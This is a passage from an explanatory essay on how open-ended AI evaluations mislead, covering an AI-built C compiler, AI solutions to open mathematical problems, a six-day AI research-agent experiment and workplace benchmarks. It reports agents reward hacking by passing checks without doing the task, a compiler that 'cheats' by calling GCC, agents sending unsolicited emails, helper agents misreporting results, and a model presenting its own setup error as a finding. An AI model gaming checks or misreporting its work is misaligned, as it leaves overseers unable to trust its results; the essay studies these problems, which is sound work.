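Counting interventions misses the help that people give before a run or build into the tests. Carlini's agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the remaining files, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel still worked, the fault had to be in a file outside that selection, so each agent could work on a different bug. The agents hadn't solved this problem themselves, and Carlini's solution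 required a compiler that already worked.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the instructions helped. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Derek Jones notes that Anthropic released the code but not the prompts. He suspects the prompts contain a lot of detailed guidance from someone who knows compilers. A reply in a compiler discussion group, *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler* (2026), adds that the prompts presumably drew on Carlini's experience with earlier models. Opus 4.6 could have benefited from what he learned in those earlier attempts even if it never saw them.

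An AI agent sometimes benefits from the earlier work of people who took no part in the test. An engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in about a week and for about $1,100. The new version covered 94% of the original's functions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the original already had a thorough set of tests, and that an existing tool called Vite provided much of the functionality. An agent asked to build a new kind of framework would not have had these advantages.

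### Code the model has already seen

Carlini's agents couldn't search the web, but Opus 4.6 was trained on text from it. Lattner is sure that the training text included the code of GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust, the language of the new compiler. Regehr similarly says that models are good at translating ideas from one programming language to another.

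The success is still informative, because much of a programmer's work consists of applying known designs. Lattner learned from GCC while building Clang, and considers it ridiculous to criticise Claude for doing the same. But he found nothing new in Claude's compiler, so the project is weak evidence of how well Claude can do work that has no good example to follow.

Agents with web access may also find a solution that someone has posted since the last test. Testers can check for either kind of help by changing the task so that no existing solution fits. For example, a tester could invent a small programming language, write its rules and a set of tests, and ask the agent for a compiler. If the agent does much worse than it did with C, its earlier success probably depended a good deal on familiar code. qingze applied the same idea by testing Fable 5 on an unfamiliar Pokémon game.

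### Failures nobody reports

When failures go unreported, a success can be almost useless as evidence of how often a model succeeds. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model completes such projects 90% of the time or only 10%. If a tester makes one attempt and would publish either result, a success is nine times as likely if the rate is 90%. But if the tester makes 20 attempts and publishes only a success, even a model with a 10% rate will probably succeed at least once, and a published success is only 1.14 times as likely if the rate is 90%.

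The lower limit of 5% depends on the same assumption. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a success rate from 0.3% to about 22%, but a reader who knows only about the success would consider 90% plausible.

Reported successes can make a new model look more reliable than it is, even when every report is honest. After a release, thousands of people may try a favourite project, and those whose agents produce a playable game or a working kernel are more likely to write about it. Readers therefore see a higher proportion of successes than actually occurred. Independent checks don't correct this, because a real success may still be the only one in twenty attempts.

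Reports from companies often lack even an independent check. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex worked for 25 hours and wrote a design tool. The only account comes from OpenAI and contains little information about the tool's quality.

### Weak tests and cheating

These projects had different tests of success, and some were easy to pass. Apple's review let through a switch that doesn't work. Cursor first announced its browser with a video, but no version that others could build. The C compiler passed 99% of the tests in ready-made suites but mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs.

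Agents revise their work until it passes the tests they can run, so those tests gradually become worse evidence of quality. Someone else can avoid this problem by running new tests after the agent has finished. Regehr's random programs were tests of this kind for the compiler, as were the ten storms in the invented flood-forecasting example. For an app, ten strangers could each try every button.

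A weak test also leaves room for reward hacking, which Kapoor and colleagues found to be common when agents work entirely alone. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents produced solutions that passed the check without doing the task. When a person guided it, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could carry out kinds of calculations that were not in its training data.

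Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats" when its compiler calls GCC for the 16-bit code. Because he disclosed this, readers can decide whether it matters. A program that secretly called GCC for everything would have passed the same tests without showing that Claude could write a compiler.

Cheating distorts results most on the hardest tasks. If an agent cheats successfully in 5% of its runs, about one in 17 of its apparent successes is false on a task it completes honestly 80% of the time, compared with half on a task it completes honestly only 5% of the time. Ambitious projects usually have low honest success rates, so a tester who hasn't read the log should be more suspicious of a surprising success than of an ordinary one.

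### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. Each reduces some of these problems but leaves a gap.

| Recommendation | Problem it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State what the test measures and what a success would imply | Arguments over what the project proved | The acceptance test may still be weak |
| Record when, why and how people step in | Hidden help during the run | Help through prompts and tests |
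| Analyse the logs and publish them | Cheating and invented information | Nobody can read every line of a long log |
| Monitor the agent while it works | Harmful or dishonest actions that people would notice too late | The monitor can also miss things |
| Do trial runs first | Failures caused by a faulty setup | The tester may fit the setup to this one task |
| Report the cost | Successes that took far more effort than they seem to | The cost of failed attempts, if the tester leaves them out |

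The first recommendation would have prevented much of the argument over the compiler and the browser. Carlini and Lin both wanted to see how long agents could work productively on a large, well-defined task, but many critics were asking whether the software was any good. Carlini listed the compiler's main faults from the start, but a headline about compiling Linux is likely to make people compare the compiler with GCC.

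Kapoor and colleagues recommend live monitoring partly because of their own experience with the phone number. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. People who read the logs afterwards can find such actions but can't undo them.

Unreported failures remain the largest gap. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting pass@k or the success rate per dollar where testers can afford it, which would help if testers counted every attempt. But none of their six recommendations is to announce a project before its outcome is known. A public list of planned attempts, with the model, budget and test of success for each, would let readers see which attempts were never reported. It would cost almost nothing compared with the runs. The list should include trial runs, because a tester could otherwise relabel a failed attempt as a trial.

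The recommendations also can't remove what a model learned in training, and publishing a project in full makes this problem worse for the next test. The code, history and design notes of Claude's C compiler are now on the web. If a later model writes a better compiler, testers will have to ask how much it learned from the first.

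## Unsolved problems as tests

Unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science are the extreme case of an ambitious task because their solutions can't be in the training text and no human score limits the result. By contrast, a later model can learn from the published C compiler. Mathematical problems are also stated exactly, so a computer can often check the answer.

Unsolved problems have limits as tests. The answer may already be in an overlooked old paper from another field, and a model that found it there would seem to have discovered it. An unsolved problem is also not necessarily hard. Specialists have failed for decades to solve some, but others are open because hardly anyone has tried them. Each problem also works as a test only once, because later models can read the solution.

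A prompt should ask the model to prove or disprove a conjecture, because the conjecture may be false, and even a capable model would then fail if it tried only to prove it. In 2007, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the mathematician Greg Kuperberg posed a problem about which operations a quantum computer could perform efficiently with the right outside help. An OpenAI model solved it in October 2026, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

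### Answers a program can check

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses a program to check each solution, which suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to test. An older puzzle from outside the collection shows how such a check works. In 2009, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch offered $289 to anyone who could colour the points of a 17 × 17 grid with four colours so that no upright rectangle had four corners of the same colour. There are about 10¹⁷⁴ ways to colour the grid, and nobody found one that worked until 2012. A program can check a proposed colouring in a fraction of a second, because it only has to look at the corners of 18,496 rectangles. The program needs no answer key, though it could still contain a bug.

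Most theorems, however, cover infinitely many cases, which no program can check one by one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Only 78 were counterexamples, and the rest were mostly general proofs. Even a disproof may require infinitely many counterexamples. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) notes that this was the case when OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in May. A test limited to answers that a program can check directly would leave out most of these results.

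### Grading a proof by machine

Testers can grade general proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. If a Lean proof passes, its conclusion follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

Someone still has to check that the conclusion is the one the tester intended. Suppose a model has to prove that a fast algorithm exists, but the formal definition of "fast" allows unlimited work in a single step. The model could pass with a useless algorithm, which would be reward hacking. A tester can reduce this risk by writing the formal statement before the run and asking other experts to read it.

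Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematics library. Leech and colleagues therefore think the statement would be hard to rig.

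By 10 October, 42% of OpenAI's results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research at this level. Experts still have to check the results without a Lean proof, so a count of successes made on the day of release may later fall.

A proof can also pass the check before anyone understands it. The October release included a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the accompanying paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", according to her husband, Aaronson. Lean can establish that a model can find a correct proof, but testers need human readers to judge whether the model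 can explain one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host is choosing party guests under a list of rules, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For example, one rule might require the host to invite Ann, invite Ben or leave out Carl. Computer scientists use the name 3-SAT for the problem of deciding whether some guest list satisfies every rule.

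With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists, about a million for 20 guests and a trillion for 40. Better algorithms avoid trying every list, but the known ones still needed about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can reduce c below some positive limit. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are also hard.

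An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, however small, the algorithm therefore needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

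The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm would not help the host. The result is evidence that the model can find proofs, but it is not useful software.

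OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower version of the algorithm, which is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP. It also doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

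Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day after OpenAI's announcement. An internal research version of Claude had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Luck is a less likely explanation when models from two companies solve the same problem separately.

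Anthropic's statement about how it obtained the result leaves out the prompt, the scaffold, the number of runs and the other problems the model tried. The prompt matters because "no human input" could still allow for a hint in how someone worded the question. The number of runs matters because it determines how much output the discovery took, which would be 14 million tokens if Anthropic ran the model once, but 14 billion if it did a thousand runs of similar length and one succeeded. Nobody outside the company could rerun the test to find out, because the model wasn't public.

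### Results on 372 problems out of 4,000

OpenAI disclosed that the model behind its October release had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, stresses that it solved fewer than 10% of them. The rate depends on what counts as a success, as these figures from Leech and colleagues' review show.

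| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any result OpenAI released | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 | 3.9% |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from problems where the model solved only special cases. Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. If that figure came from a different list of problems, that may explain much of the difference. A rate on open problems depends on which problems are on the list, and a developer can raise it by leaving out the hardest ones.

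OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The 199-page paper on the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing.

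The three-hour average also covers only the results, so it excludes the time spent on failed problems. If each failed problem took as much computing as a solved one, the project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per released result. If the model worked longer on the failed problems, the cost was higher.

OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results. For the others, a reader can't tell whether the prompt suggested a method or revealed which answer the researchers expected. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't say how many attempts the model made at each problem, so the 9.3% could be its success rate on a first try or a form of pass@k. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so its results didn't show what customers could do with the models on sale at the time.

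Even an incomplete account is more useful than a list of successes. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. The published solutions would look the same if it had tried only 20, a success rate of 50%.

### Results from November

On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). The first is about linear programming, which means finding the best plan under simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. Existing efficient algorithms could need more arithmetic steps when the prices and quantities had more digits. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning the number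 of steps it needs depends only on how many foods and nutrients there are.

The second solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear programme form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and a common way to find the best plan is to walk along the edges from corner to corner. According to the conjecture, a fairly short walk exists between any two corners. OpenAI's disproof passed a check in Lean. The two solutions show why a test should leave the outcome open, since one proved that something exists and the other that a widely studied claim is false.

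Earlier in the month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question can't get by with exponentially less reading of the input than an ordinary computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean, and Aaronson, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), reports that human experts have also understood it. Because the model and the startup's system produced the result together, learning how much the system contributed would require testing the same model on the same problem in a plain scaffold.

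The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, involved more human help. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeta function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its predicted value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. Alpöge released it as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

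The code is 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to grade by reading. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement.

A correct proof doesn't show who did the difficult part. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the work, first to an easier version of the problem and then to an area of mathematics where two ideas might be combined. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model achieved together, but not whether the model would have succeeded alone or with a less knowledgeable user. OpenAI's partial result on the zeta function had also been public for six weeks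 and may have helped. To measure the model's share, Alpöge would have to publish the full conversation, including both sides' failed suggestions.

### Whether benchmarks had predicted this

GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath showed that models had become very good at difficult mathematics. But the benchmark's questions have known answers, and even a perfect score would have put OpenAI's internal model only two points ahead of Astra. That difference wouldn't have shown that the internal model would produce results on hundreds of open problems.

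Experts who followed the field closely were also surprised. On 1 September, Fortnow and Gasarch agreed that it might be a while before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the Riemann announcement whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things any more.

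Earlier results on open problems were a better warning. In May, Gasarch had suggested that AI solutions like the one to Erdős's distance problem might remain rare, but in September he admitted that this "did not age well". OpenAI published its ten solutions in August and began training a new internal model on the 28th. By 21 September, that model had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The October release followed two weeks later. However, these counts come from different lists of problems and different amounts of effort, so extrapolating from them isn't safe.

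A proper test of whether benchmarks predict such results would need several models with different FrontierMath scores. Each would attempt the same open problems with the same token budget, before any solutions became public. If the models ranked in the same order on the benchmark and the open problems, the benchmark would be a useful guide. Testers would have to choose a benchmark that none of the models had saturated.

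### Reach and success rate

A model that solves an open problem shows that it could do so under the conditions of that run. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model produced nothing to release are harder to interpret. The best possible score on an ordinary benchmark is close to 100%, but nobody knows how many of these problems have a proof anyone could find, so the model may have solved a small part of what was possible or most of it.

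The success rate is also hard to apply to a new problem, because a model that fails a problem once may keep failing it. Suppose the model tried each of the 4,000 problems once. If it had the same 9.3% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts at each would solve about 62% of them, but if it always solves the same 9.3%, more attempts would solve nothing new. The published results fit both cases. A mathematician whose problem the model has just failed to solve would need to know which case is closer to the truth before paying for nine more attempts.

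## Whether the results carry over to research and ordinary work

A mathematician working on an open problem needs only one correct proof, and Lean can confirm it. Most other work has neither advantage. Suppose a company uses a model to process 1,000 invoices a day, and the model gets 98% of them right. Nobody knows which 20 are wrong, so the company must either pay someone to check all 1,000 or accept the mistakes. Knowing that the same model had refuted a famous hypothesis wouldn't help the company with this problem.

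People who think peak performance misleads also argue that models have practised most on the kind of work that is easiest to test, so their scores would overstate what they can do elsewhere even if every benchmark were fair. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Testers also favour checkable tasks, because they are easy to score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself lists automatic scoring among five systematic differences between its time-horizon tasks and real ones. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that most benchmark tasks are clearly defined and self-contained.

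Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test with a setup that companies had trained their models for less, but there was too little early data to be sure.

Ambitious projects often share the weakness that a program can score them. The C compiler had test suites, the moon landing had a simulator, and many of the open problems had Lean to check the proofs. To find out whether success on such projects carries over to research and ordinary work, testers need a long, hard task that no program can score.

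### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second CRUX experiment, which followed the one with the iPhone app. In what the researchers call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good research paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

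The first paper was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and its question was how to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resembles the old. The authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped set budgets they thought were large enough to answer them.

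The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning in OpenClaw. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own tokens, further credit for experiments on rented chips, and full access to the web. It could start helper agents and check its remaining time and money at any point. One helper reviewed the finished paper as a referee would, seeing only the paper and a review form from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

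People stepped in three times. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to read. The authors then rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
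| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa of AISI, who graded the persona paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the other run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called that conclusion "a huge leap".

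The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The persona agent also produced a small result that interested the graders. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

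Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking either. The agents started with claims that would have been easy to convince people of, and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

Before the runs, twelve of the paper's coauthors predicted the outcome without seeing the research questions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical faults expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but it didn't.

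### The five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on the logs and identified five recurring failures:

1. Poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The agents tested ambitious hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up when the results were weak. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five.

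2. Uncreative responses to criticism. The reviewing helper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

3. No return to the beginning. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them in the first 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't work. It could have started a helper with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but it rarely used helpers that way.

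4. Poor use of time and money. Both agents finished with more than half of their token money unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

5. Instruction drift, which means losing track of instructions over a long run. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid review from the best outside tool, and only one of them used it.

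The second failure matters most for the argument about checking. If an AI reviewer can tell good research from bad, companies could use it to train models on research, much as they use test suites to train them on programming. Kirgis and colleagues see signs that the reviewer can do this but can't confirm it, because it was given only two papers, both bad, and would have rejected them even if it rejected everything. A proper test would also include good papers, like the positive controls that evaluators use when testing for dangerous abilities.

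### A second model and scaffold

Many failures in long runs turn out to be faults in the scaffold, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same limits on time and money. To keep the agent from stopping early, this scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper if the agent finished with budget left, and the agent had to continue.

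GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, so its main experiments were again too small and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The paper had badly formatted figures and no novel contribution. However, it used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was better than Opus 4.8's approach of mostly shifting the data artificially.

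The second run makes it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw or a peculiarity of Opus 4.8 caused the failures. It can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because both changed at once. The instructions also remain a possible cause, since nearly all of them were the same in both runs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed it towards a paper about a negative result.

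### Objections to the experiment

Both papers were rejected, but with only two attempts, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence early and plan to test more papers. They also note that the failures were the same in all five of their runs, including two trial runs and the one in Codex. The logs are therefore better evidence than the two grades. They show how the agents failed, and an agent that gives up its best idea after a few hours will probably do so on other questions too.

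The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Blind conference review, the usual alternative, has problems too. NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. Several of the faults don't depend on the grader's taste, such as the extra page and the lack of any figure in the main text of the persona paper, where the original had 15. But neither grader judged a human paper under the same conditions, so nobody knows how harshly they would have judged one.

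The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate, which its members disclose in the paper. They recruited coauthors who disagree with them, and those coauthors still dispute whether the agents lacked creativity or had merely stuck to an early conclusion. In their essay for general readers, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), they say they would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team next time. They released the logs of the persona run so that others can check their reading, but couldn't release the detector run's logs at the time because that paper wasn't public.

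A reader of the essay objected that the experiment measured OpenClaw as much as the model. A scaffold can handle budgeting time, remembering the goal and deciding when work is good enough, so a better one might fix several of the five failures without any change to the model. Two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed had also thought the scaffold might explain a failed run.

The run in Codex partly addresses this. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models also crashed the session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the persona run, and the agent lost some of what it had learned at each restart. Kirgis and colleagues think the crashes made no meaningful difference because the two papers were about equally bad. This reply is weaker, because the run with more crashes got the lower grade and two runs are too few to show that the crashes were harmless.

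They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the trial runs. It made broad changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems. Fable 5 couldn't take part as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The result dates from the middle of 2026 and may not hold for the newer models that have come out since.

### METR's judgment tasks

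In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research, and models did poorly on these too. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation resembles the work the CRUX agents struggled with, because someone has to decide what is worth measuring before any engineering starts. But a score of zero doesn't show whether models have improved, since last year's models might have scored zero too. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative tests were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising.

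Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which at first seems to contradict these results. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

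Agents can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. AI as Normal Technology refers to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, research would go about twice as fast. For a tenfold increase, they would have to speed up about 91% of the work by the same factor. Research could therefore double in speed while people still chose the questions and interpreted the results. A tenfold increase would be much harder to explain unless the agents also had better judgment.

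### Work at Epoch AI

Much office work is as hard to check as research. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on 11 tasks based on its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt per task without human help.

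Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, satisfying 65% of the items on the grading list on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusion. Human testers make the same mistake of under-eliciting models.

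Hong repeated the exercise in November with the next generation of models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

A model's score on a checklist can rise for a long time before any of its work becomes usable. Suppose a task has 20 essential items and faults occur independently. A model that satisfies each item 95% of the time will produce faultless work only 36% of the time. At 99% per item, the figure rises to 82%. A small improvement in an already high score may turn a model that needs constant correction into one that a company can mostly leave unsupervised.

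Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch AI's researchers removed chart-making from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work. As with GDPx, the score on the remaining tasks understates how much of the work models can take over.

Allowing only one attempt also makes the test stricter than ordinary work. A manager who gets a cluttered graphic from a new designer explains what is wrong and asks for another version. Epoch AI's results show what a model delivers without such feedback, as full automation would require. They show less about how much time a model could save an employee who corrects its work.

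### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that someone had paid for, and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a professional's. The measure gives no partial credit, because a customer who orders an animation needs the whole animation. According to a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's article, the collection contains 240 projects in 23 fields.

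In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and roughly 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, an increase from 2.5% to 41.3% would be from about six successes to about 99.

The freelance results are the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a program can check. Human judges decide whether the work is good enough, and the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But Anthropic published the figure for a model it sells. Customers who handed over every project would still get unacceptable work on almost six in ten, and they would have to inspect each delivery to find out which.

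According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures in 2025 were work below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. The file problems look much easier to fix, because an agent that opens its own files before sending them would catch many such faults. Fixing poor quality may require better taste or skill.

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that sceptics mistake models being worse at hard-to-check work for models not improving at it. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on such work. He argues that most tasks can be checked eventually, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

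The Remote Labor Index supports Todd's view of the rate of improvement. The CRUX experiment and METR's judgment tasks measured only the models' level of ability, so they can't contradict him on the rate, but models did worst in the areas where he expects slower progress. A company choosing a model today needs to know its level of ability, while someone planning for the next few years needs to know the rate of improvement, which requires repeating the same test on several generations of models.

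### Right every time

The company with the invoices also faces the problem that a model able to do the task may not do it correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models succeed on every attempt at tasks that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November, has 544 prompts in 20 categories, some with pictures. In one picture, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

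The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Each family starts from a question that is easy to explain, needs no special knowledge, and looks absurd to get wrong. Kelly and colleagues measure success in several ways, and they call the difference between the last two measures in this table the family reliability gap.

| Measure | What it rewards | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
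| Pass@1 | Being right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Being right at least once | 100% |
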